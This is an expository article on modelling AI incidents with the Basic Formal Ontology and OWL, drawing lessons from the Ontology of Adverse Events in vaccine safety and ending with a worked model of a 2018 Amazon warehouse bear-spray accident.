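The last class in the table is for information. The novel *Moby Dick* exists as long as any copy of it does, whether on paper or on a chip. Software belongs in this class too. Neuhaus (2025), in *Dispositions and Roles of Generically Dependent Entities*, points out that BFO's current version doesn't let anything in this class have a disposition, function or role. A car's brake pads can have a function, but the software that stops the brakes from locking can't. The restriction extends to qualities, so strictly speaking Microsoft Windows can't become less buggy. This matters for AI because anyone who wants to record that a language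 model tends to invent facts will run into the same restriction.

Smith suggested a workaround to Neuhaus, which is to attribute the disposition to the physical things that carry a copy. Neuhaus's example is a scary fairy tale. The tale counts as scary if everything that carries it has a disposition to scare. In the notation of the warehouse example, with `GDC` for "generically dependent continuant" and `only` meaning that every carrier has to meet the condition, this becomes:

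```
ScaryContent EquivalentTo (GDC and (carriedBy only (bearerOf some DispositionToScare)))
```

This requires no change to BFO, but Neuhaus finds it unconvincing. A printed book, a braille edition and a computer chip have almost nothing physical in common that could explain why all three frighten children. Ownership is also a problem, because the Coca-Cola company owns its logo, but a customer who buys a bottle owns the paint that carries it. Neuhaus would rather change BFO so that information can have its own dispositions and roles. A story or program could then lose a disposition only if its parts or their arrangement changed, as when an author rewrites a frightening scene. This seems closer to how engineers talk about software, but the proposal is not part of the standard.

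### Writing definitions and reusing terms

BFO also comes with a method for building more specific ontologies. *Challenges in Realism-Based Ontology Design* gives definitions the form "S =def. a G which Ds", where G is a broader class and D is what distinguishes S from the rest of G. For example, a cell is an anatomical structure that has the outer surface of a membrane as its boundary. "Anatomical structure" is defined the same way, and the chain of definitions continues up to a class in BFO.

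Developers give each class in the ontology only one parent by hand. Smith and Ceusters (2010) argue in *Ontological realism* that when a class has several hand-written parents, developers tend to mix up different ways of classifying things and may have to make a later correction in several places. A reasoner should infer any further parents. Their example is "blood glucose measurement", whose definition combines "portion of blood" from an anatomy ontology, "glucose" from a chemistry ontology and "act of measurement" from an ontology of laboratory work. A reasoner can use this definition to find the other classes the measurement belongs to.

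For AI incidents, this would mean keeping the kind of failure and the kind of harm in separate hierarchies. The reasoner could then find the incidents in which a perception failure led to an injury, without anyone having to decide whether to classify by failure or by harm first. Some successful ontologies are less strict. *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies* (Sterner, Witteveen and Franz, 2019) mentions that the anatomy ontology for the fruit fly *Drosophila* allows a class to have several parents in some cases.

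Borrowed terms keep their original identifiers. If two projects use the chemistry ontology's IRI for glucose, their data about glucose connect without further work. Smith and Ceusters call mappings between overlapping ontologies "typically fragile and costly", and want to avoid them by having only one ontology cover each subject. The Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies (OBO) Foundry, a group of projects that follow common rules, tries to organise biology and medicine in this way. Its members include the Ontology of Adverse Events, which covers harm to patients.

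The method also restricts which terms an ontology can include. Smith and Ceusters exclude "other diabetes" and "known allergy" because these terms describe what doctors know as well as what is wrong with the patient. They also want evidence that at least one instance of each class has existed. In AI taxonomies, the first rule would count against catch-all categories such as "other harms" and against including the word "alleged" in the definition of an incident. The second would count against any category of disaster that has not yet happened. *Proposed actions are no actions* applies the same realist approach with a different upper-level ontology and argues that a proposal to do something is not a kind of action. By the same reasoning, a risk that nobody has seen come true is not a kind of incident.

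Projects can work around these restrictions. Smith and Ceusters intend the strict rules for "reference ontologies" of settled science and allow looser "application ontologies" where research is still exploratory, as most research on AI risk surely is. A project can also represent a forecast as information about a possible event.

### What the ISO standard requires

In 2021 BFO became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838-2, which ISO (2021), the International Organization for Standardization, published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The requirements are in Part 1 of the same standard. An upper-level ontology has to have:

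- terms that aren't specific to one subject, with definitions in ordinary language that don't go round in circles;
- a version in OWL 2, and one in Common Logic, a more expressive language;
- a demonstration that the OWL version follows logically from the Common Logic version;
- documents that explain its purpose, how its managers maintain it, and how it deals with a long list of topics, from space and time to causality and fiction.

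BFO has both an OWL version and a Common Logic version because OWL can't express everything in BFO. Many of BFO's relations hold at a particular time. For example, a leg is part of a table until somebody replaces it. This involves three things (the leg, the table and the time), but an OWL relation connects only two. BFO's OWL version therefore uses relations that hold at some time or at all times. If an injured worker is recorded only as having been an employee at some time, readers can't tell whether the worker still had the job on the day of the accident. Common Logic can include the time in the relation but, like first-order logic, it isn't decidable.

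ISO also sets conditions for more specific ontologies that claim to conform to BFO. Adding their terms to BFO must not create a contradiction. Each term must either have a single chain of parents leading up to BFO or be a "defined class", which combines other terms logically. "Non-smoker" and "pet" are examples. `PhysicalHarmIncident` from the warehouse example could also qualify, because its definition combines a class of incidents with a class of harms.

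Parts 3 and 4 of the standard, both published in 2023, cover two other ontologies, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE) and TUpper, respectively. BFO's inclusion in the standard is therefore evidence that it is well documented and broad, but not that it categorizes the world better than the other two.

### Two alternatives to BFO

DOLCE also separates things that persist from things that happen, though it calls them endurants and perdurants. The main difference is that BFO's developers want categories that exist in the world whatever people think, whereas DOLCE's categories reflect human language and thought. For example, DOLCE can separate the light a petal reflects from the colour people perceive. That might be convenient for severity ratings, because two scales could apply to one injury without either having to represent its real severity.

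The Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO) is a tool for conceptual modelling, which means deciding what a database or program needs to represent before building it. UFO makes the same basic division and adds an account of social matters such as intentions. It also has a class for relationships between people or organisations, which could suit incidents where the main question is who owed what to whom. But UFO is large and theoretical, and people without training in ontology find it hard to use.

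BFO's biggest advantage for an AI incident project is probably that many ontologies already use it. The project can borrow their terms for things like bones, diseases or drugs. But most of these ontologies are biomedical, so they would be much more useful for describing injuries, such as a broken wrist, than legal harms, such as a false arrest.

### The dispute over realism

BFO's developers call their approach ontological realism. They hold that the classes in an ontology should represent kinds of things that exist in reality, which they call universals, rather than people's concepts. Sterner and colleagues illustrate the practical risk of mixing the two with an imaginary ontology that defines a gene as "a concept used by biologists" and a regulatory region as a piece of DNA, and makes the regulatory region part of the gene. A reasoner would infer that a piece of DNA is part of a concept.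 In a large ontology, mistakes like this can spoil search results without anyone noticing.

In 2010 Gary Merrill published a detailed critique of Smith and Ceusters's realism. He accepted many of their complaints about older medical terminologies but didn't think the remedies depended on realism. According to Sterner and colleagues, he objected that realists had no workable test for whether a term refers to a universal, and that science didn't need a metaphysical principle here.

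In *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, Lord and Stevens (2010) worked through several examples in which realism seemed to make an ontology more awkward or less useful. For example, printers, screen designers and biologists describe colour with different models, none of which is the real one. PATO, an ontology of qualities built on realist principles, adopted one model, so anyone with data in another has to convert it and may lose detail.

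A second example was body mass index, which doctors divide into ranges such as "overweight" and "obese". The cut-offs are conventions that make a continuous measurement easier to discuss and search. Lord and Stevens saw no clear place for such ranges in an ontology that is supposed to contain only what exists. Severity levels for AI incidents would raise the same problem.

Lord and Stevens also found plain errors, which they blamed on using English where physicists would use mathematics. PATO listed "velocity" as a synonym of "speed", but its definition of acceleration relied on velocity having a direction. They credited realism with discouraging needless layers of abstraction, but wanted developers to be free to depart from it for good reason, and noted that most realist ontologies already did so in practice.

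Smith and Ceusters wrote *Ontological realism* as a reply to Merrill, but much of it also bears on whether realism is worth the effort. They describe realism as a method, not a doctrine. Someone who doesn't believe in universals, they say, can treat all talk of them as talk about how scientists use words and still get the practical benefits. They admit that there is no simple recipe for identifying universals, but add that there is none for deciding whether a scientific claim is true either. They compare their aim to the international system of units, which is useful because everyone accepts the same constraints in advance. As evidence, they cite about 75 life-science projects that were using BFO by 2010, and errors that the method had exposed. For instance, the editors of the Gene Ontology dropped the term "unlocalized protein complex", which confused a kind of complex with a gap in biologists'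 knowledge.

This reply defends common rules well, but accepting it means accepting much of Merrill's point. If people who reject universals get the same benefits, the benefits must come from the rules. The BMI example is also a weaker objection than it seems, because an ontology can include "person with a BMI of 30 or more" as a defined class. Lord and Stevens are still right that somebody has to spend time learning and applying the rules, and that the benefits have to justify that time.

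Researchers have measured how hard the rules are to apply. In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) asked eight BFO experts to sort 46 everyday travel terms, such as "taxi" and "drinking a beer", into BFO classes. On average, the experts agreed with the researchers' own answers 51% of the time. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

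Two of BFO's best-known critics ran this study and helped to choose the "correct" answers, so the 51% partly reflects their reading of BFO. This doesn't affect the 0.52. The test used an older version, BFO 1.1, and deliberately covered 23 of its 39 classes, including some that people rarely need. Experts did somewhat better on the classes that appear most often in real ontologies, so a project that mostly uses the five in the table might get more consistent results. But these experts were sorting familiar things, and editors of an incident database would probably do worse without training or worked examples to copy. However, Stevens and colleagues cite earlier work by Keet that found some evidence that upper-level ontologies make modelling more consistent.

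Sterner and colleagues propose a way for databases to work together without agreeing on what their terms mean. Biologists have never settled where one species ends and another begins. An analysis of 151 bird classifications covered 19,260 pairings of a name with a meaning, and only 11 were used consistently across all the classifications. Biologists cope by tying each species name to a type specimen, one preserved organism to which the name always applies. They can then disagree about which other organisms belong to the species and still know they are discussing the same one. AI incident databases could try something similar by agreeing on one real event as the reference case for each category, while each sets its own boundary around that case. This would fit McGregor's wish to let each group keep its own taxonomy. But somebody would still have to work out how the boundaries relate before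 counting anything across databases, and Sterner and colleagues claim only that software could do this "at least in principle".

### Harm, fairness and severity

None of BFO's 38 classes is for harm, fairness or severity. BFO deliberately leaves such terms to more specific ontologies. ISO's standard lists topics that an upper-level ontology must cover. The list includes mythology and religion, but not harm or value.

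A project that uses BFO and adds a class of harms has to decide, for example, whether "harm" means the event in which a worker injures a wrist or the injured wrist itself. Databases often blur the two, and separating them would make records easier to compare. But BFO can't be used to determine whether a rejected loan application harmed the applicant, or whether the rejection was unfair. Two groups with opposite views on these questions could each write an ontology that fully conforms to BFO.

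The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD counts them as hazards. Both definitions of "incident" could become defined classes under BFO, each with its own IRI. A reasoner would find no contradiction between them and could list the events that belong to one class but not the other. That list would help anyone comparing the two databases, but it wouldn't show which definition to adopt.

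Severity depends on agreement in much the same way. Doctors had agreed on BMI cut-offs before anyone tried to put them in an ontology. An ontology could hold severity levels for AI incidents just as easily, once the people who run the databases had agreed where each level begins.

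## What happened when medicine tried this with adverse events

In medicine, an adverse event is something harmful that happens to a patient after a treatment, such as a seizure after a vaccination. Since about 2010, a group of researchers has maintained the Ontology of Adverse Events (OAE), written in OWL and built on BFO. It is probably the closest precedent for an ontology of AI incidents, because reports of adverse events, like reports of AI incidents, come from many people and often don't establish what caused the harm.

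Many of the reports that OAE's developers work with come from two US databases. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports about vaccines from anyone, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for drugs. VAERS staff read each report and label it with terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a vocabulary that regulators and drug companies use worldwide. A report of a numb arm might get the term "hypoaesthesia". MedDRA makes the reports searchable, but its terms have no logical definitions for a reasoner to use.

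### Dropping causation from the definition

*OAE* (He, Sarntivijai and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ontology's central definition changed. The first version defined an adverse event as an abnormal bodily process "induced by a medical intervention". Recording a fever after vaccination as an adverse event therefore required knowing that the vaccine had caused it. This is often impossible to establish for a single patient, and both US databases explicitly don't assume it. The developers decided that their definition left "too large a gap between the ontology and actual practice".

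The revised definition is weaker. It defines an adverse event as an abnormal bodily process that occurs after a medical intervention, whether or not the intervention is known to have caused it. A subclass, "causal adverse event", covers cases where the cause is known. The AI Incident Database (AIID) avoids a similar problem by recording alleged harms.

In BFO's terms, the vaccination and the fever are both processes, and the patient is a material entity with the role of patient. Somebody planned the vaccination and nobody planned the fever. The relation `inducedBy` is a special case of `precededBy`, so anything a vaccination induced must also have come after it. In simplified notation, the two definitions look like this:

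```
AdverseEvent SubClassOf (AbnormalBodilyProcess and (precededBy some MedicalIntervention))
CausalAdverseEvent EquivalentTo (AdverseEvent and (inducedBy some MedicalIntervention))
```

A reasoner can identify a causal adverse event but not an adverse event, because only the second line is an equivalence. He and colleagues had a good reason for not making the first line an equivalence too. A fever that starts a year after a flu vaccination is an abnormal process that follows a medical intervention, but it is most likely unrelated to the vaccine. If the first line were an equivalence, the reasoner would class every illness that follows a vaccination as an adverse event. A better definition would need to specify, among other things, how soon after treatment an event has to happen. The developers hadn't formalised those criteria, so a person has to decide what counts as an adverse event.

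Once someone has recorded that a fever is an adverse event and that a vaccination induced it, the reasoner classifies the fever as a causal adverse event. This saves very little work, because a person has already done the difficult part, which is establishing causation. If nobody knows the cause, the fever stays in the parent class. Under the open-world assumption, this doesn't imply that the vaccine was harmless.

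He and colleagues admit that researchers can seldom give a definite yes or no about causation. OAE therefore also has terms for the methods doctors use to assess causation, such as a five-level scale from "not related" to "definitely related". An analyst can then search for all events rated "possibly related".

The new subclass also fits awkwardly with ontological realism. Yongqun He and colleagues reserve "causal adverse event" for cases with definitive evidence, so in practice it means "adverse event with a known cause". But whether the vaccine caused the fever doesn't depend on whether anyone has shown it. Barry Smith, one of their co-authors, had joined Ceusters in excluding "known allergy" from reference ontologies because it partly describes what doctors know. OAE's developers seem to have made an exception because people who report adverse events need the distinction.

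### One parent by hand and another by inference

OAE's developers follow BFO's practice of giving each class one parent by hand. Many adverse events fit in two places. Inflammation of the respiratory system, for instance, is a kind of inflammation and also a kind of respiratory event. The developers put it under inflammation, because the clinical outcome often matters more to doctors than the location. They then describe the location with a term from Uberon, an existing anatomy ontology, and leave the second parent to the reasoner:

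```
RespiratoryInflammationAE SubClassOf InflammationAE
RespiratoryInflammationAE SubClassOf (locatedIn some RespiratorySystem)
RespiratorySystemAE EquivalentTo (AdverseEvent and (locatedIn some RespiratorySystem))
```

1. Every respiratory inflammation event is an inflammation event, and every inflammation event is an adverse event.
2. Every respiratory inflammation event is located in the respiratory system.
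3. It therefore meets the definition of a respiratory system event, and the reasoner adds that class as a second parent.

A search under either heading now finds the event. He and colleagues tried this on the respiratory events linked to one flu vaccine, and the reasoner finished within seconds. This part of OAE most clearly works as intended. It helps that anatomists agree on which organs belong to the respiratory system, and that others had already put this knowledge into an ontology. In 2014, 883 of OAE's roughly 3,090 terms came from Uberon.

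### The influenza vaccine study

The best-known test of OAE compared seasonal flu vaccines made from killed virus, which are injected into muscle, with those made from weakened live virus, which are sprayed into the nose. *Ontology-Based Combinatorial Comparative Analysis of Adverse Events* (Sarntivijai, Xiang and colleagues, 2012) used 37,621 VAERS reports about four killed vaccines and 3,707 about FluMist, the only live one. VAERS then held 616,215 reports on 75 vaccines.

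VAERS doesn't record how many people received each vaccine, so nobody can calculate from it how often an event follows vaccination. Researchers instead compare reports with reports, using the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (share of this vaccine's reports that mention the event) ÷ (share of other vaccines' reports that mention it)

For example, 606 of the killed-vaccine reports (1.6%) mentioned Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The PRR was 4.63, so these reports were more than four times as likely to mention the syndrome as reports on other vaccines.

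For each vaccine group, Sarntivijai and colleagues kept the MedDRA terms that met three conditions:

- a PRR of at least 2;
- a chi-square score above 4, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time;
- a mention in at least 0.2% of the group's reports, which came to 75 reports for the killed vaccines and 8 for the live one.

Eighty terms passed for the killed vaccines and 118 for the live one. The researchers removed the 31 terms that appeared on both lists, along with uninformative ones such as "no adverse event". This left 48 over-represented terms for the killed vaccines and 68 for the live one.

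They used the ontology only at this point, matching the MedDRA terms to OAE terms and looking at where these fell in OAE's hierarchy. Of the 48 killed-vaccine terms, 13 concerned nerves and muscles, including paralysis and muscular weakness. Of the 68 live-vaccine terms, 15 concerned inflammation and the respiratory system, such as bronchitis and a blocked nose. The researchers suggested that the nasal spray might explain the second pattern.

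The statistical analysis had therefore produced both lists, and identified the two most serious killed-vaccine events, Guillain-Barré syndrome and paralysis, before anyone applied OAE. OAE added the grouping, which makes it easier to notice that numbness, weak reflexes and muscular weakness might belong together. A reader could easily miss this in an alphabetical list of 48 terms.

People also did some of the grouping. OAE's category for behavioural and neurological events contained 25 killed-vaccine terms and 15 live-vaccine terms, so it didn't separate the two vaccines very well. "Manual examination" showed that the killed-vaccine terms clustered around muscles and movement and the live-vaccine terms around pain in the head. The category is also broad enough to include chills and chest pain, so a count of "neurological" events depends on where OAE's developers chose to put such events.

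The researchers didn't take full advantage of the ontology either. At least seven of the 68 live-vaccine terms they counted described mistakes or circumstances rather than anything wrong with the patient's body, which OAE's definition excludes from adverse events. One of these, "expired drug administered", was the most frequent term on the list, with 503 reports.

Sarntivijai and colleagues concluded that the live vaccine was less likely to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, though they called for further studies. Their data didn't show how many people had received each vaccine, and an ontology can't supply those counts. They cited a separate study of US health-plan members that did have them. It found 23 cases among about 2.7 million people after the killed vaccine and none among 157,838 after the live one. At the killed vaccine's rate, one would expect only one or two cases among 157,838 people,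 so finding none is weak evidence of a lower risk.

### Was OAE better than the alternatives?

Sarntivijai and colleagues also sorted the same terms with MedDRA and with SNOMED CT, a very large terminology for patient records that does have logical definitions. They judged OAE the best of the three. SNOMED CT was so detailed that it scattered related events, for example by putting "edema" (swelling) and "edema of pharynx" in different branches. They found it unclear whether MedDRA's hierarchy classified events by body part or by biological process, although several of their examples came from an older vocabulary that MedDRA grew out of.

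This comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers judged the results by inspection and one of them, Yongqun He, leads OAE's development. Two years later, He and colleagues acknowledged that precision (the share of retrieved items that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant items that are retrieved) still needed to be measured. Without these figures, it is hard to know whether OAE's groups are more accurate or only look tidier.

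*Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues, 2019) describes a rival project, OntoADR, which keeps MedDRA's terms and gives them logical definitions borrowed from SNOMED CT. It defines "Hepatitis B", for example, as an inflammation of the liver that the hepatitis B virus causes. In a pilot study, eight people searched for the MedDRA terms relevant to five medical conditions. Their precision was 27% higher and their recall 34% higher with OntoADR than with MedDRA's own browser. The study was small and OntoADR's developers ran it, but it suggests that logical definitions can help people find the right records.

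Bousquet and colleagues also explain why nobody can simply convert MedDRA into an ontology. MedDRA has five levels. In the March 2021 version, these ran from 27 broad classes, mostly for organ systems, down to 24,820 "preferred terms" and 83,291 narrower terms, according to *Propensity-Score-Matched Evaluation of Adverse Events Affecting Recovery after COVID-19 Vaccination*. Many of the links between levels follow medical specialties, even though the levels look like classes and subclasses. "Sudden death" is under "cardiac arrhythmias", for example, because cardiologists are likely to look for it there. If a programmer turned every such link into a `SubClassOf` axiom, a reasoner would infer that all sudden deaths are heart rhythm disorders.

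MedDRA's maintainers have a much simpler solution. For important safety topics, experts compile a list, called a Standardised MedDRA Query, of relevant terms from across the hierarchy. Bousquet and colleagues object that these lists take a long time to write, can miss terms and vary with the experts who write them. But an analyst can use one without learning any logic.

### Why the reports stayed in MedDRA

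He and colleagues intended OAE to complement MedDRA, because both US databases require MedDRA codes. Anyone who wants to use OAE on these reports therefore has to match the terms first. In 2019, Bousquet and colleagues counted about 1,900 OAE terms with a MedDRA match, covering 9% of MedDRA's preferred terms. OAE had a single term for bleeding in the upper digestive tract, for example, whereas OntoADR found 27 relevant terms in MedDRA.

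The 9% figure probably understates OAE's usefulness, because relatively few terms account for most reports. Bousquet and colleagues cite Nadkarni and Darer, who found that 3,705 preferred terms covered 95% of the reports in the FDA's drug database over most of a year. If OAE's developers matched the common terms first, as seems likely, OAE could have covered far more than 9% of reports.

Gaps in OAE still discouraged people from using it. In *Trivalent influenza vaccine adverse symptoms analysis based on MedDRA terminology using VAERS*, Du, Cai and colleagues (2016) studied 638 serious reports from 2011 with 1,410 different symptoms. They thought OAE could provide a better hierarchy than MedDRA, but it didn't yet include all the symptoms, so they used MedDRA's broadest classes. When a symptom belonged to several classes, they chose whichever came first in MedDRA's official order, which they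 admitted might be subjective. One of them, Cui Tao, had co-written the main paper on OAE two years earlier.

Filling the gaps is slow. An expert spent about 750 hours checking and completing OntoADR's definitions for 1,935 terms, or around 23 minutes per term. Automatic matching with SNOMED CT had already provided at least a partial definition for 55% of preferred terms, but these needed checking too. Other organisations own MedDRA and SNOMED CT, so OntoADR's developers couldn't release it until they had settled the rights, whereas anyone can download OAE.

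### OAE since then

According to the OBO Foundry (2026), OAE now has 10,829 terms, about three and a half times as many as in 2014, so the 9% figure is almost certainly out of date. But even if every OAE term matched a different MedDRA preferred term, OAE would cover less than half of the 24,820 preferred terms MedDRA had in 2021.

Development of OAE has been uneven. BioPortal's *Ontology of Adverse Events* (2026), a page in an online library of biomedical ontologies, lists 40 uploads in 2015 and none between September 2022 and April 2026. In the current version, 468 classes have no definition. Two more specialised ontologies that build on OAE appear to have stalled. BioPortal's *Ontology of Vaccine Adverse Events* (2016) shows no upload since May 2016, and BioPortal's *Ontology of Drug Adverse Events* (2019) shows none since January 2019.

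The vaccine extension had seemed promising. In *The Ontology of Vaccine Adverse Events (OVAE)*, Marcos, Zhao and He (2013) entered 87 kinds of adverse event from the official leaflets of 63 vaccines, with figures for different age groups. Because a rate such as 10% can't describe a single patient, they added a class for populations of vaccinated people. They could then ask which events were most common across vaccines, and found that 43 of the 63 leaflets listed pain at the injection site.

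He and colleagues later wrote that nobody could have done this analysis without an ontology, which seems too strong. Marcos and colleagues counted the adverse events for each vaccine by searching class names for the words "associated" and "adverse event". They could have gotten the same count from a spreadsheet with one row for each pair of vaccine and event.

Researchers still use OAE. He, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Updated profiling of COVID-19 vaccine adverse events using VAERS case reports*, analysed about a million reports up to June 2024. This time they used OAE to remove terms that don't describe a harm, such as "white blood cell count normal". For the three original vaccines, this removed 48 of the 146 terms that had passed the statistical tests, or about a third of the apparent warning signs. They then used OAE to group the events that were much more common in reports about one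 sex. The events more common in reports about men more often involved the heart, and those more common in reports about women more often involved sensations or the injection site.

A definition is useful in practice for removing such terms, though a list of excluded terms would work as well once somebody had compiled it. Yongqun He co-authored this study as well as the ones from 2012 and 2013, so OAE's main users still seem to be the people who build it.

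### Why the Gene Ontology spread

Some biomedical ontologies are more widely used than OAE. Many biologists routinely use the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do and where in the cell they do it. Researchers at databases for the fruit fly, yeast and the mouse started it in 1998. Commonly, an experiment singles out a few hundred genes, and software tests whether any of the ontology's categories, such as "DNA repair", contains more of those genes than chance would explain. These tests apply to the ontology's own categories, whereas in the flu study the tests applied to single MedDRA terms and people looked for groups afterwards.

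Adoption was probably easier partly because the people who wrote the Gene Ontology's terms also ran the databases, so they could start using the terms at once. Valerie Wood, for example, manages a database on fission yeast and, according to the OBO Foundry, has contributed to the Gene Ontology since it began. OAE's developers had no control over VAERS or the FDA's drug database. The AIID's editors do control their database, since they choose their own categories and enter the data themselves.

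The Gene Ontology also had no equivalent of MedDRA to displace. Each database had described genes in its own way, and no regulator required a particular vocabulary. Biologists had a strong reason to want a common one, because related genes often do the same job in very different species, so a discovery about yeast may help explain a human disease. The ontology began as fairly simple hierarchies with definitions in English, and its developers added most of the formal logic later. Its success is therefore better evidence for shared terms and steady upkeep than for OWL reasoning.

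An ontology can also spread without displacing the vocabulary people already use. In February 2026, the Mondo Disease Ontology became available in the patient-record software of Epic, a US company. IMO Health, which supplies terms for that software, had linked more than 25,000 existing clinical terms to Mondo's identifiers and added nearly 5,000 rare-disease diagnoses. Doctors can keep choosing the terms they know, and the software records Mondo's identifier in the background. The OBO Foundry reports that this raised coverage of rare genetic diseases to 75%, from 51% with the standard international disease codes alone.

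## Describing an AI incident in BFO and OWL

On 5 December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a can of bear repellent. The spray contains an irritant from chili peppers, and dozens of workers had trouble breathing. Youn (2018) reported in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* that 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and that 30 more received treatment at the scene.

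The accident is Incident 2 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), where it has 17 reports. It has a definite date and place, and nobody disputes that it hurt people, so it should be one of the easier AI incidents to describe in BFO and OWL. The model below is an illustration, not a published ontology. Its treatment of causes comes from the Ontology of Adverse Events (OAE).

### Where the sources disagree

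Even this accident has some loose ends:

- **The cause.** On the day itself, Morris (2018), in *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital*, wrote that the can fell off a shelf. Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 12072018* (2018) explained that this was a preliminary finding, and that an automated machine had in fact punctured the can.
- **The number of people.** Youn's figures add up to 54. Nieto-Munoz (2018), in *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical*, also gives 54, but the article opens with one worker in critical condition and "another 24" seeking treatment, which makes 25 where Youn has 24. A union president spoke of "80 plus workers".
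- **The machine.** ITPro's *Amazon warehouse robot accident leaves 24 hospitalised* pointed out that nobody had explained what "automated machine" meant. The labels from CSET's harm taxonomy in the AI Incident Database give the machine's type and level of autonomy as unknown or unclear.
- **Who described the machine.** The CSET description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 2* attributes the phrase "an automated machine punctured" to Amazon's spokesman. Youn attributes almost the same words to a spokesman for the township, and the Amazon statements in that article mention only "a damaged aerosol can".

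So the injuries are well documented, but it is not clear that the accident involved an AI system at all.

### Choosing a BFO class for each element

| Element | BFO class |
|---|---|
| The machine, the can, the workers | Material entity |
| Amazon | Material entity (a group of people) |
| Amazon's position as deployer of the machine | Role |
| The machine's control program | Generically dependent continuant |
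| The machine's movement, the puncture, the workers' illness | Process |
| The can's tendency to spray when something pierces it | Disposition |
| A news report | Generically dependent continuant |

Two of these choices are debatable. "Injury" could mean a worker's inflamed throat, which is a material entity, or the coughing and struggling for breath, which is a process. The model treats the injury as the process, as OAE does for adverse events. The model also treats Amazon as a group of people. This is convenient, but a company can owe money that none of its people owe, so a lawyer might well want a different class.

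### Writing the statements

The following triples record what the later reports agree on. The prefix `W` marks names that belong to this model, and names that start with an underscore are blank nodes:

```
W:machine     type             Machine
W:machine     madeBy           _:maker

W:operation   operationOf      W:machine
W:operation   executed         _:program
W:puncture    hasParticipant   W:can
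W:puncture    inducedBy        W:operation
W:illness     type             PhysicalHarm
W:illness     hasParticipant   W:workers
W:illness     inducedBy        W:puncture
W:workers     groupSize        54

W:event       hasPart          W:operation
W:event       hasPart          W:puncture
W:event       hasPart          W:illness

W:Amazon      bearerOf         W:role1
W:role1       type             DeployerRole
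W:role1       roleTowards      W:machine

W:article     type             NewsReport
W:article     isAbout          W:event
```

The role has its own name because it connects a company to a particular machine. Amazon can then be the deployer of this machine and the developer of another.

The relation `inducedBy` comes from OAE. He et al. preferred it to "caused by" because a treatment usually harms a patient through a chain of smaller processes. In their model, neighbouring processes in the chain share a participant. A fuller model of the warehouse incident would add the release of the spray between the puncture and the illness. The can takes part in both the puncture and the release, and the spray takes part in both the release and the illness.

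The 54 workers appear as one group with its size recorded as a number. If each worker had a separate blank node instead, a reasoner couldn't infer that there were 54 people, because OWL allows several nodes to refer to the same person.

Neither Youn nor Nieto-Munoz names the machine's maker, so the model represents it with the blank node `_:maker`. A search for machines that Amazon made won't return this one, and a reasoner won't infer that another company made it. If the maker's name becomes known later, an editor can add it without deleting anything.

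Recording the maker as a company called "Unknown" instead would be a mistake, because every machine without a known maker would then have the same maker. A count of accidents by manufacturer could rank "Unknown" first.

### Recording claims without asserting them

The AI Incident Database's *Warehouse workers* page lists Amazon as both developer and deployer in the incident. The main record words this as an allegation that Amazon "developed and deployed an AI system". The triples above include Amazon's role as deployer, since the machine was working in Amazon's own warehouse. They don't include the claims that the machine was an AI system or that Amazon developed it. Those can go in a named graph, along with a note of who made them:

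```
GRAPH G:aiid {
    W:machine   type          AISystem
    W:event     type          AIIncident
    W:Amazon    bearerOf      W:role2
    W:role2     type          DeveloperRole
    W:role2     roleTowards   W:machine
}
GRAPH G:firstDay {
    W:illness   inducedBy     W:fall
}
G:aiid       statedBy   W:AIID
G:firstDay   statedBy   W:Morris
```

The analyst chooses which graphs to give the reasoner. Loading both graphs wouldn't produce a contradiction, because a can may fall off a shelf and also be punctured by a machine. The reasoner would infer that the fall and the puncture both led to the illness, which no source has suggested.

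The same method works when the harm is in doubt, as when a lawsuit alleges an injury that the company denies. The triple that classifies something as an injury belongs inside the lawsuit's graph. Someone following BFO's realism strictly would also avoid writing that the lawsuit `isAbout` the injury, because if the allegation is false, there is no injury. It is safer to link the lawsuit to the people and the company it names, since they certainly exist.

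If a conversion of the AIID strictly kept claims separate, nearly the whole database would end up in graphs of claims. An analyst would then have to decide which claims to accept before a reasoner could infer much from them.

### AI incidents with and without causation

AI incidents can have the same two levels as adverse events in OAE, one without causation and one with it:

```
AIOperation EquivalentTo (operationOf some AISystem)

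AIIncident SubClassOf (Process and (hasPart some Harm)
                               and (hasPart some AIOperation))

CausalAIIncident EquivalentTo (AIIncident and
    (hasPart some (Harm and (inducedBy some AIOperation))))
```

An AI incident in this sense is a process that includes both a harm and the operation of an AI system, whether or not one led to the other. A causal AI incident is one in which the operation led to the harm. The axioms refer to the system's operation, and not just its participation, because a laptop running a chatbot would participate in an injury if someone were hit with it.

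The second axiom is not an equivalence, for the same reason as in OAE. If it were, a night shift at a warehouse would be an AI incident if it included both a robot's operation and a worker's unrelated paper cut.

Suppose the analyst accepts the AIID's claims and loads `G:aiid` with the main triples. The ontology also states that every physical harm is a harm and that `inducedBy` carries over from step to step, so that whatever induced the puncture also induced the illness. The reasoner can then work out the following:

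1. The machine is an AI system, so `W:operation` is an AI operation.
2. The operation induced the puncture and the puncture induced the illness, so the operation induced the illness.
3. The illness is a harm and part of `W:event`, which the AIID classes as an AI incident.
4. `W:event` is therefore a causal AI incident.

An inspector could now ask which companies deployed the machines in causal AI incidents:

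```
SELECT ?event ?company WHERE {
    ?event       type          CausalAIIncident .
    ?event       hasPart       ?operation .
    ?operation   operationOf   ?machine .
    ?role        roleTowards   ?machine .
    ?role        type          DeployerRole .
    ?company     bearerOf      ?role
}
```

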